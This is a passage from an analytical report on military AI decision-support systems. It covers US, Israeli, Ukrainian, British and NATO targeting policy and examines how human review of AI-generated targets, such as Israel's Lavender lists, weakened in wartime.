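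Meanwhile, NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to the whole national security enterprise. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum's wording is narrower, since a company that asked for a limit once and then gave way would hardly have shown a repeated pattern. Still, suppliers negotiating after the Anthropic case would have reason to be careful.

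The order against supplier control also has a defensible purpose. A headquarters that has retired its older programs could be in danger if a company switched off the replacement during a battle. But a clause against sudden shutdowns could solve that problem and keep the agreed limits on use, which "any lawful use" removes.

### Layering, drift, conversion or displacement?

The same texts look different when sorted by how the change happened.

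| Change | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 and AI-DSS, 2012–2026 | Policy drift | The rule still covers weapons alone, while software takes a growing part in choosing targets |
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Layering | Broad duties for all military AI joined the directive, which stayed in force |
| Section 1533 and the duty to report waivers | Layering | Congress added assessment and notice without changing who approves a strike |
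| "Any lawful use", January 2026 | Displacement | Suppliers must give up their own limits and accept the law as the only one |
| Supply chain designations, March 2026 | Conversion, though disputed | The Pentagon turned laws it associated with foreign adversaries on a domestic supplier |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Layering | A chapter on AI-initiated action joined procedures in which people start each action |
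| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Displacement | It rescinded the earlier memorandum and its guidance |

Whether the label "policy drift" fits depends on the directive's purpose. If the directive was meant only to keep weapons from malfunctioning, its effect hasn't changed, and AI-DSS are a separate subject. The label fits if the purpose was to protect human judgment over the use of force, and the directive's best-known sentence supports that reading. Officials also had a chance to widen the directive's scope in 2023, when they cited advances in technology as a reason to revise it, but they still confined it to weapons. They may have thought the ethical principles and ordinary targeting procedure were enough.

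The judges disagreed about a question close to whether the supply chain designations are a case of conversion. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where a rule's wording is ambiguous, and much of this dispute depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". According to the petition, the majority took those words to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made a supplier's motive irrelevant. On that reading, the law had always covered a company like Anthropic, and the Pentagon was only applying it.

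The doctrine would move from layering to displacement if a later edition or order made AI-initiated action the normal procedure. For now, Bloomberg describes such action as something commanders may need in future.

If high-level rules usually have strong defenders, they should mostly survive while people add to them or let them drift. Directive 3000.09 and the statutes fit that pattern, but National Security Memorandum 25 lasted less than two years. In the theory, however, a rule's survival depends on who can block a change, not on how high-level the rule is, and nobody could stop a new president from replacing a predecessor's memorandum.

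### Should Congress set a minimum?

The White House argues that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI. It adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, so a delay may lead to more deaths. It also says that competitors are not waiting. The argument is reasonable if a delayed system is better than the staff work it would replace, but NSPM-11 doesn't name a system that oversight delayed or estimate how long any delay lasted.

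Directive 3000.09 can't have delayed decision support, because it doesn't cover such systems. MSS reached every armed service while the directive was in force. The complaint about delays is more convincing for purchasing, where the memorandum orders agencies to adopt new models from several suppliers faster, but they can do that without shortening the legal review of each strike.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth a week after the memorandum that a hurried rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a badly tested system into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from both weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems".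 The existing directive doesn't address those recommendations.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence act. Liang reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. In the warehouse case, an investigator could use those records to find out why the building came third on the list. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If the analyst discovered the grain merchant in time, the near miss would be recorded there rather than lost when the nomination was cancelled.

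The provisions deal with autonomous weapons and military AI, so how far they would apply to decision support depends on how the final text defines those systems. Even this draft, as Liang describes it, would not require a person to approve every strike. A person on the loop could instead supervise, with adequate data and the ability to intervene. The draft would completely bar AI only from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its Republican majority accepted a text that two senior Democrats had largely written. Members of both parties evidently thought the military could adopt AI quickly and still be subject to such rules.

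*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for robust protections in the same act. The best argument for a statute is that it would be harder to change than a policy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the president replaced a whole framework with one signature. With a law, Congress would at least have to vote publicly before anyone could lower the minimum.

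A fixed minimum review time could do harm when people must act very quickly, such as a Patriot crew facing a large missile salvo. Congress could avoid this by setting different minimums for self-defence and planned strikes. Ensuring attention by law would be harder, since a person can satisfy a rule requiring human approval with a hurried click. Investigators could more easily enforce a duty to record who looked at what, and for how long.

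The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer specific requirements. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the full House passed its bill, which includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. No published report shows a final act by early December.

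The Pentagon is organising its autonomous forces without waiting for Congress. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners aim to have it working by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

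## How did Israel's checks on AI-generated targets change before and during the Gaza war?

The Israeli military had spent four years building the staff and software to produce targets faster when Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. It loosened its targeting rules within hours of the attack. Intelligence officers say that some reviews of people marked by the software then took 20 seconds. The military replies that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

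### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

In 2019 the Israeli military created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, the division's "machine" produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him. It also quotes a member of the division, who said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target closely and felt judged by how many targets they produced. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that Kochavi was comparing rates of production, not strikes or approvals.

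Misbar (2025), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the leaders of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, cut Arabic specialists and removed commanders who resisted AI. By October 2023 engineering and technical staff made up 60 per cent of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation, Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and an internal audit found that the software had trouble with such distinctions. Arabic specialists are the people most likely to notice such mistakes.

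### What the three systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023, the military acknowledged using it and said that it helps "to produce targets at a fast pace".

Officers who used Lavender say it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It learned from data on known members and looked for similar patterns in everyone else. A book by Unit 8200's commander suggests these patterns might include frequent changes of phone or address, which people also make to survive in a war. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

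"Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have gone home. It mostly has to infer this from a phone, so the house can be wrong even when the name is correct. If 90 per cent of the names are correct, the tracking is correct 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, then only 81 per cent of alerts concern a fighter who is at home.

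### The orders of October 2023

In earlier wars, the Israeli military allowed only senior fighters to be killed at home with civilians around them. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there, a process called incrimination. Several people discussed each case and a legal adviser approved it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Intelligence staff could do this by hand for a few dozen names.

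At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, first reported the order. Officers had previously approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. For other strikes, the limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The new order required senior commanders' approval only for strikes that were close to a sensitive site, such as a school, or that endangered far more people than the limit allowed. Warning shots on roofs became optional, and officers rarely used them.

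Another order, issued late on 8 October, capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day. That would have allowed only 25 strikes a day if each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians. The leadership removed the daily cap two days later.

The air force went through much of its bank of vetted targets within days, and superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a set number of new ones daily. Sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021, the air force ran out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 the military reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. A shortage of targets had once limited the bombing, whatever the rules allowed, and software that kept adding targets removed that limit without requiring a change in the rules.

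### The sample and the 20-second review

The best-known account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that the system was only an auxiliary tool for about two weeks. Staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found it about 90 per cent accurate in identifying a link to Hamas. After that, the army gave general approval to adopt its lists, and officers no longer had to ask why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

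A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the remaining check on suspected junior fighters was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human". An assessment of expected civilian deaths still had to follow.

Checking for a man's voice could reveal that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was the cause of most of Lavender's mistakes. The check also could not catch a police officer whose calls resembled a fighter's.

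A longer check may have been feasible. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours. Two hundred analysts could do that in four working days, and Kingsley describes hundreds of intelligence officers searching for targets. Ten minutes would not be enough for the old incrimination process, but someone could at least open the evidence. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check, saying that a junior fighter was not worth the manpower and that in war one had to accept the errors.

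### What does 10 per cent of 37,000 mean?

If Lavender had a 10 per cent error rate, it wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. The military did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many it did attack, so this figure is not a count of people killed by mistake. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that no independent body audited the error rate.

Even a perfectly conducted sample gives only an estimate. With a sample of 300 names, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the list could contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The error rate also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which brings in people who look less like known fighters. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and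 10 per cent of them are wrong, while lowering it adds 17,000 more, of whom 30 per cent are wrong. The list then has 7,100 wrong names, nearly twice the 3,700 expected if the 10 per cent rate applied to the whole list.

The figure also depends on what counts as an error. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". A reviewer who used the same definition would count the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

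Finally, the 10 per cent figure doesn't count the other people in the house. A strike on a correctly identified fighter could kill his family and neighbours, and the estimates of how many people were at home were often crude. Kingsley reports that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. One house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. If four-fifths of the area's residents had left, the method would predict about three people inside. The military struck the house in November 2023, aiming for a tunnel. Two brothers who survived said that 52 people were there and at least 42 died.

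### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own, stricter directives. Commanders then had to weigh each strike's expected advantage against the expected civilian harm. UPI (2024) reports that Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, also publicly defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information.

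In June 2024, the military publicly gave a similar account of the Gospel, saying that the system directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, the analysts investigate, and an authorised officer decides. An intelligence official confirmed to the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald carried, that an officer's approval is required. The military told the Post that if anything its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but it has not published figures that would let outsiders test this.

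Some of the evidence supports the military. Kingsley found that verification varied between units, and that some officers would confirm a man as a fighter only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. B.'s 20 seconds therefore cannot be generalized to the whole army. B. also trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

The military's denial that any of its systems predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said a system had ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also said people make the final decision. The military may distinguish between ranking suspects and identifying them, but the system he described was much more than a database.

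The military told the Guardian that its legal policy on who may be a target had not changed during the war, and later acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed. Both statements can be true, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law and a commander can relax them without changing the law. The disagreement is about how officers used the limit of 20. If they treated it as a ceiling and still judged each strike, the military's description is accurate. One of Abraham's sources, A., said they treated anything below it as permitted, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

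### Which claims have separate support?

Nearly all the reporting on review practice comes from unnamed soldiers, most of whom could not legally speak. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its accounts of Lavender with the Guardian, and that Fortune could not verify them. The Guardian's story is therefore not a second source. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the systems.

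The Times investigated separately. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content, but some of its unnamed sources may also have spoken to +972.

| Claim | Original account | Separate support |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel speeds up target production | +972 Magazine's sources | The military says so itself |
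| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter | Two of Abraham's sources | Kingsley reports an order setting the limit at 20, and the military accepts that its rules changed |
| A listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a fighter | Abraham's sources | Three officers told Kingsley this happened in some units, but the military denies it was policy |
| Staff checked a sample and found about 90 per cent accuracy | Abraham's sources | None in Kingsley |
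| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | B. | None in Kingsley |
| "Where's Daddy?" signals that a person is at home | Abraham's sources | Kingsley describes software that matched phones to home addresses, but does not name this program |

The looser limits also appear in evidence that doesn't depend on soldiers' accounts. In a note on its contribution to the Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the conflict monitor Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

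The accounts disagree on dates. B. said the limit for junior fighters fell from 15 civilians to five after a week and later rose again, whereas Kingsley reports a standard limit of 20 until 5 November. Individual headquarters may have set their own limits below the general one. Another of Abraham's sources, E., said mass strikes on junior fighters lasted only a week or two. If so, they were ending just as Lavender received general approval, so the approval mattered less than Abraham suggests. But another source said the army did not begin tracking everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war, when its brigades entered Gaza.

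### An order or a habit?

The limits changed because of an order, issued in response to a shock, that replaced the old ones within a day. The order's date and hour are known, and it came before the new practice. Just Security quotes unnamed officials who acknowledged that the military was hitting targets it would earlier have thought not worth the risk to civilians. The order also came two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender, so the software cannot have caused it.

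It is less clear how the review of names shrank, because accounts conflict. If Abraham's sources are right, the army authorised officers to rely on Lavender, so this change was also ordered. If the military is right that its directives always required an independent examination, then the units that accepted a listing as proof were breaking their own rules, which fits Snook's concept of practical drift. The military's denial clears its policy but implies poor supervision, since it told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone, yet three officers said their units did rely on it alone.

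Habit played a part whichever account is right. B. said that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but after finding that it was usually right, they checked only that the target had a man's voice. People often check a machine less as they come to trust it, but these officers did so while commanders were shouting for more targets. Junior staff also made large decisions alone. One source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of strikes had fallen.

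Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, brief reviews were useful to the army because they produced a record of approval for every strike. Abraham's sources describe the review as a rubber stamp, which is consistent with this argument, but the argument is about leaders' motives, and most of those sources worked at lower levels. A simpler explanation is that commanders wanted more strikes and thought the error rate acceptable.

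| Question | Before 7 October 2023 | October 2023 | From late January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Proposes structures and ranks suspects | Also supplies names of junior fighters on a large scale | Still helps find targets, with fewer strikes on junior fighters |
| Who must approve? | Several officers and a legal adviser for a strike on a person at home | Mid-ranking officers, for most strikes | Mid-ranking officers for most strikes that endanger up to 10 civilians |
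| What checks come before approval? | Full incrimination of a few dozen people | From careful listening to a 20-second check, depending on the unit | Independent examination, according to the military |
| Who answers for an error? | Commanders, on paper | Commanders, on paper, with few reviews that counted civilian deaths | Commanders, on paper, with a panel examining hundreds of strikes |

### Did any check come back?

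The military restored some limits on civilian deaths. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all deadly strikes, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Kingsley judged that the rules were still far looser at the end of 2024 than before the war.

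By April 2024 the army had also stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, Abraham's sources said. They gave American pressure as one reason. The war had also wrecked the information the method relied on, since most homes were damaged or destroyed and nearly everyone had moved. E. thought the army mainly wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The army could have used Lavender less for all these reasons without checking any name more carefully.

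The military fired nearly 15,000 munitions a month into Gaza in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Analysts may therefore have had more time to review each target, but Kingsley gives no review times for either period.

The Israeli military was slow to improve its checks on who was in a building. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned that its method of counting civilians was inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged their colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. Reviews after strikes rarely counted the civilian dead, so officers could hardly tell how inaccurate the estimates were.

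Kingsley describes no new rule for identifying people that replaced the reported reliance on Lavender. The military's June 2024 explanation also gives no date for any restoration of checks, because the military maintains that analysts always had to investigate. Unit 8200 has meanwhile worked on its own large language model. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the military did not answer when The Guardian asked how the unit keeps its models, including this one, from worsening inaccuracy and bias.

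## Have other armed forces followed the same path?

American troops were using Maven's first software years before US targeting doctrine had a chapter on AI. Britain wrote a directive on AI before it awarded the main contracts for its new targeting programme. Ukrainian gunners adopted software that volunteers had written, and the government caught up later. NATO bought a finished American system and has to run it for members whose rules differ.

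### Ukraine: volunteers first, ministries later

In 2014, the year Russia first invaded, a volunteer group called Army SOS wrote Kropyva, a program for tactical planning and artillery calculations. A scout enters a target's coordinates on an Android tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest battery. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva. Other developers built GIS Arta, which shares enemy positions in real time. Some experts call such programs "traditional software". It is unclear whether they contain any machine learning, and if not, they are forerunners of AI-DSS rather than examples.

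In November 2022, Forbes Ukraine ran a headline about "IT chaos", with hundreds of thousands of soldiers using different programs written by volunteers. The government formally introduced a common platform, Delta, in February 2023, three months after the New York Times had described it in use. The defence ministry had created Delta with NATO partners to give commanders a live map for planning attacks. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes developers later adding features such as automated target recognition while units were fighting, with updates arriving in days.

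It is much harder to establish who must approve a Ukrainian strike. Coordinates go straight to the nearest battery, which suggests that junior officers often decide, but a battery may still need permission from above. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that another system, Griselda, delivers intelligence within 28 seconds. That delivery time doesn't show how long the battery commander then looks at the target, or how much expected civilian harm would oblige him to ask a superior. Neither Nadibaidze and colleagues nor Kreps identifies the approving officer.

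One formal rule, on messaging apps, certainly came later. Soldiers had coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because both were convenient. In September 2024 the Ukrainian government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and calibrate missile strikes. The ban protects Ukrainian secrets but does not add any checks on targets.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, calls Ukraine's arrangement a "wartime adoption system". Public fundraising pays for equipment within days, a state programme called Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close to the troops. Such closeness can help oversight, as when soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Maven's developers that an algorithm was failing. But improvised tools leave poor records. Kreps notes that the messaging apps fragmented them,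 so an investigator might never be able to reconstruct a strike caused by a fault, even if the unit got the fault fixed quickly.

### Britain: a directive that covers decision support

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) set out five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Officials had issued a detailed directive internally by May 2024, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public version, JSP 936, appeared that November as the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

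Unlike US Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers decision support. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and software that develops courses of action, so the program that ranked the warehouse third would fall under it. JSP 936 requires staff to assess a project's ethical risks at the outset and again if the project changes materially ("must"). It only recommends that they identify alternative sources of information when AI gives an operator advice ("should"), though this would help the analyst looking at the warehouse.

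Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable checks. Every use of AI gets a risk rating, from minor to critical, which determines who can approve it. The organisation can approve minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical cases go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. Each organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

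All of these approvals apply to systems rather than individual strikes, so a minister could approve a targeting program once and staff could then use it for thousands of nominations. The rating also measures residual risk, which is the risk left if every safeguard works as intended. Officials might rate a program "moderate" because they expect an analyst to spend ten minutes on each nomination. If a backlog later cuts that to one minute, the rating depends on a safeguard that has mostly gone, even though nobody has altered the software or its purpose. The directive requires staff to manage risk throughout a system's life, so a diligent officer could notice the change, but only if somebody measures review times.

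The fullest official account of the directive in practice is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had named a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". The biggest problem in the officers' statements was a shortage of qualified people, and some officers relied on experts who helped them on top of their main jobs. The report is a self-assessment. It doesn't give the number of systems that went to ministers, failed an assessment or left service, and it doesn't examine any targeting program.

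The Ministry of Defence's outside advisers discussed AI-DSS in December 2025, after a presentation by Blanchard. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a warning that current debates look at isolated examples and miss "the long-term trajectory". According to the minutes, if legal and ethical checks increasingly run through systems designed around a machine's requirements, human oversight could become secondary to those requirements. The panel had last met ten months earlier, and members asked to meet more often.

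The directive's first large test is likely to be Asgard, a programme meant to help land forces find and strike targets faster. The ministry announced it in October 2024, and 26 companies won four-year contracts in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The rules came first for Asgard, but the cover note to JSP 936 says that a "large number" of AI projects were already under way. It calls the directive an "ideal end state" and lets teams that cannot yet comply plan a route to compliance. The wording is weaker for AI already in service, which "should" meet the requirements as far as possible.

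The rules may also loosen before Asgard is mature. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing the Financial Times, that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. The same month, the head of the armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the wider plan to connect British sensors, commanders and weapons, known as the Digital Targeting Web, is also still more concept than capability.

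### NATO: one program, many rulebooks

When NATO bought its version of MSS in spring 2025, American staffs had been developing and using the program for almost five years. The alliance already had principles for the responsible use of AI, which JSP 936 describes as closely aligned with Britain's. But in November 2024, a few months before the purchase, a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

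The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the official wordings. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A lawyer could probably defend the same procedure under all three, but practice differs. According to Kreps, NATO officials at Naval Air Station Sigonella in Sicily have acknowledged that members set different confidence thresholds and operational rules for their AI systems.

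Suppose the warehouse appears on a shared NATO map with its score of 0.8. One member's staff send anything above 0.75 to a lawyer, while another's require 0.9 or a second source. If the first member nominates the warehouse and the second provides the aircraft, the second may assume the warehouse has met the stricter standard. A shared map makes this mistake easier because entries that passed different tests can look identical.

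Britain's directive addresses part of the problem. The ministry always applies British law and ethical rules to AI it uses abroad, and an organisation that uses foreign AI must satisfy itself that the product meets British policy. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI, because the responsible officer "should", rather than must, be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it acceptably. These rules do not settle who approves a strike when an analyst, a commander and a pilot from three different countries work from the same list.

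Kreps would standardise the thresholds. High-confidence identifications could authorise immediate action, medium-confidence ones would go to a human, and low-confidence ones would require more intelligence. Every recommendation would carry a record of the model version, threshold and evidence behind it. The record would help in the warehouse case, since the second member could see which standard the entry had met. Shared thresholds would make allies act more alike, but they are riskier than the record because a score of 0.99 could let an ally strike before anyone had found the grain merchant.

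RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that European forces change how they delegate authority so they can target quickly and on a large scale, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Members of an alliance might delegate to different ranks, so a decision that a major can make in one contingent could require a general in another.

| Question | Ukraine | United Kingdom | NATO |
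|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Shares enemy positions, calculates artillery fire and, in Delta, recognises some targets | Asgard, still in development, is meant to speed up finding and striking targets | MSS combines data and shows possible targets on a shared map |
| Who must approve? | Unclear for strikes, though targets can go straight to a battery | Officials or ministers for risky systems; JSP 936 doesn't assign approval of strikes | Depends partly on members' own rules |
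| What checks come before approval? | Unclear, and probably different between units | Risk assessment, legal advice and testing of the system | NATO's principles, plus thresholds that differ between members |
| Who answers for an error? | Unclear where units improvise and keep poor records | Named people at each stage of a system's life | Each state for its own forces, with shared contributions hard to separate |

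### China and India

Much less is known about China, whose institutional processes Ruzic describes as opaque to Western observers. He infers its approach from exercises, industrial policy and published strategy. He describes two articles by Wang Ronghui, published in the Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, in May 2023 and September 2025. They set out "dissipative warfare", which aims to spread disorder through an enemy's military, political and economic systems. On Ruzic's reading, Wang sees the time Western forces spend on human review as an opening to exploit.

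If that reading is correct, Western planners can learn from it how an opponent might attack their procedures. It doesn't show how a Chinese staff checks its own targets, and newspaper articles on strategy don't show what staffs have been ordered to do. China therefore can't yet be placed on any of the four points.

Kreps says that India's military deployed Akashteer, an AI-enabled air-defence network, in 2024 before fully codifying its procedures, which gave a short-term advantage but left doctrine behind. She covers this in one sentence and doesn't say which procedures were missing, though missing rules on who may fire would matter much more than missing maintenance instructions.

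### Which came first, the rules or the use?

The table includes only written rules about military AI or about the particular system. Under a broader definition, the rules always came first, because the law of war and ordinary targeting procedure were in force before any of these AI systems.

| Case | Order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Unclear | The 1988 inquiry examined one shootdown, not the rules under which the Navy first used the system |
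| Patriot | Both together, then use overtook the rule | Guidance against automatic mode came with fielding in 1984, and crews switched to that mode in 1991 |
| Maven | Use before rules | Troops had the software in 2017, ethical principles followed in 2020 and a doctrine chapter on AI in 2026 |
| Israel | Both together | By Abraham's account, the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks of wartime use |
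| Ukraine | Use before rules | Gunners had Kropyva from 2014, and the government formally introduced Delta in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Rules before use for Asgard, use before rules for older projects | JSP 936 came before Asgard's contracts but after many other AI projects had begun |
| NATO | Principles before use | The principles existed by November 2024 and NATO bought MSS in spring 2025 |
| India | Use before rules | Kreps reports that deployment came before full procedures |
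| China | Unclear | Public sources reveal strategy but not practice |

Armed forces don't always adopt targeting software first and regulate it afterwards. Britain had a directive before it awarded Asgard's contracts. With only nine cases, two of them blank, the table can't show how common each order is, or whether writing rules first leads to more careful review. A Ukrainian battery with its own drone over the target may check the target better than a headquarters with an approved risk assessment and a backlog.

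The pattern may also partly reflect what governments publish. Britain has released its rules but very little about how staff use AI to choose targets. Ukrainian officials and companies have advertised their software but said little about who authorises a strike. If Ukraine had detailed secret rules in 2014, outsiders would see the same public record.

The cases are also not independent. NATO's program is American, and American staff sent Ukraine possible targets that Maven had helped to find. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and that it can now train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. If British practice comes to resemble Ukraine's, copying could explain the resemblance just as well as a general tendency could.

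War alone could explain many of the differences, regardless of how long the systems have been used. Ruzic argues that Ukraine can adapt so quickly because an existential threat makes people accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. He thinks other countries can copy particular methods but not those conditions. Israel had used targeting software for years, but it loosened its limits within hours of an attack. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming blocks human control. In those cases, the jamming ends the operator's oversight, however carefully the operator checked targets before.

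If war weakens checks, they should weaken when fighting starts and recover when it eases, in new systems as well as old ones. If length of use weakens them, they should also weaken in years without fighting. Patriot's history fits a mixture of the two. Automatic mode became normal during the 1991 war, but the Army then kept it for twelve years and shortened its crews' training. The Indian case is slight evidence against the war explanation, since Kreps doesn't link the early deployment of Akashteer to any fighting. The British officials who want looser rules have neither a major war of their own nor long experience with Asgard. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", so the expectation of war may be enough to make officials want looser rules.

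Asgard could eventually help researchers tell the two explanations apart, because Britain wrote down its standards before the contracts began. They would need review times and rejection rates from several peacetime years and from any later operation. They would also need to know which strikes went wrong, but in *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

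## Do people check recommendations less the longer they use a system?

The artillery targeter who told Manson about clicking "Accept" had distrusted Maven at first. The Israeli officer B. recalled that his colleagues stopped looking for Lavender's mistakes once they found it was usually right. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, claims more generally that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. It calls the effect measurable but gives no measurements.

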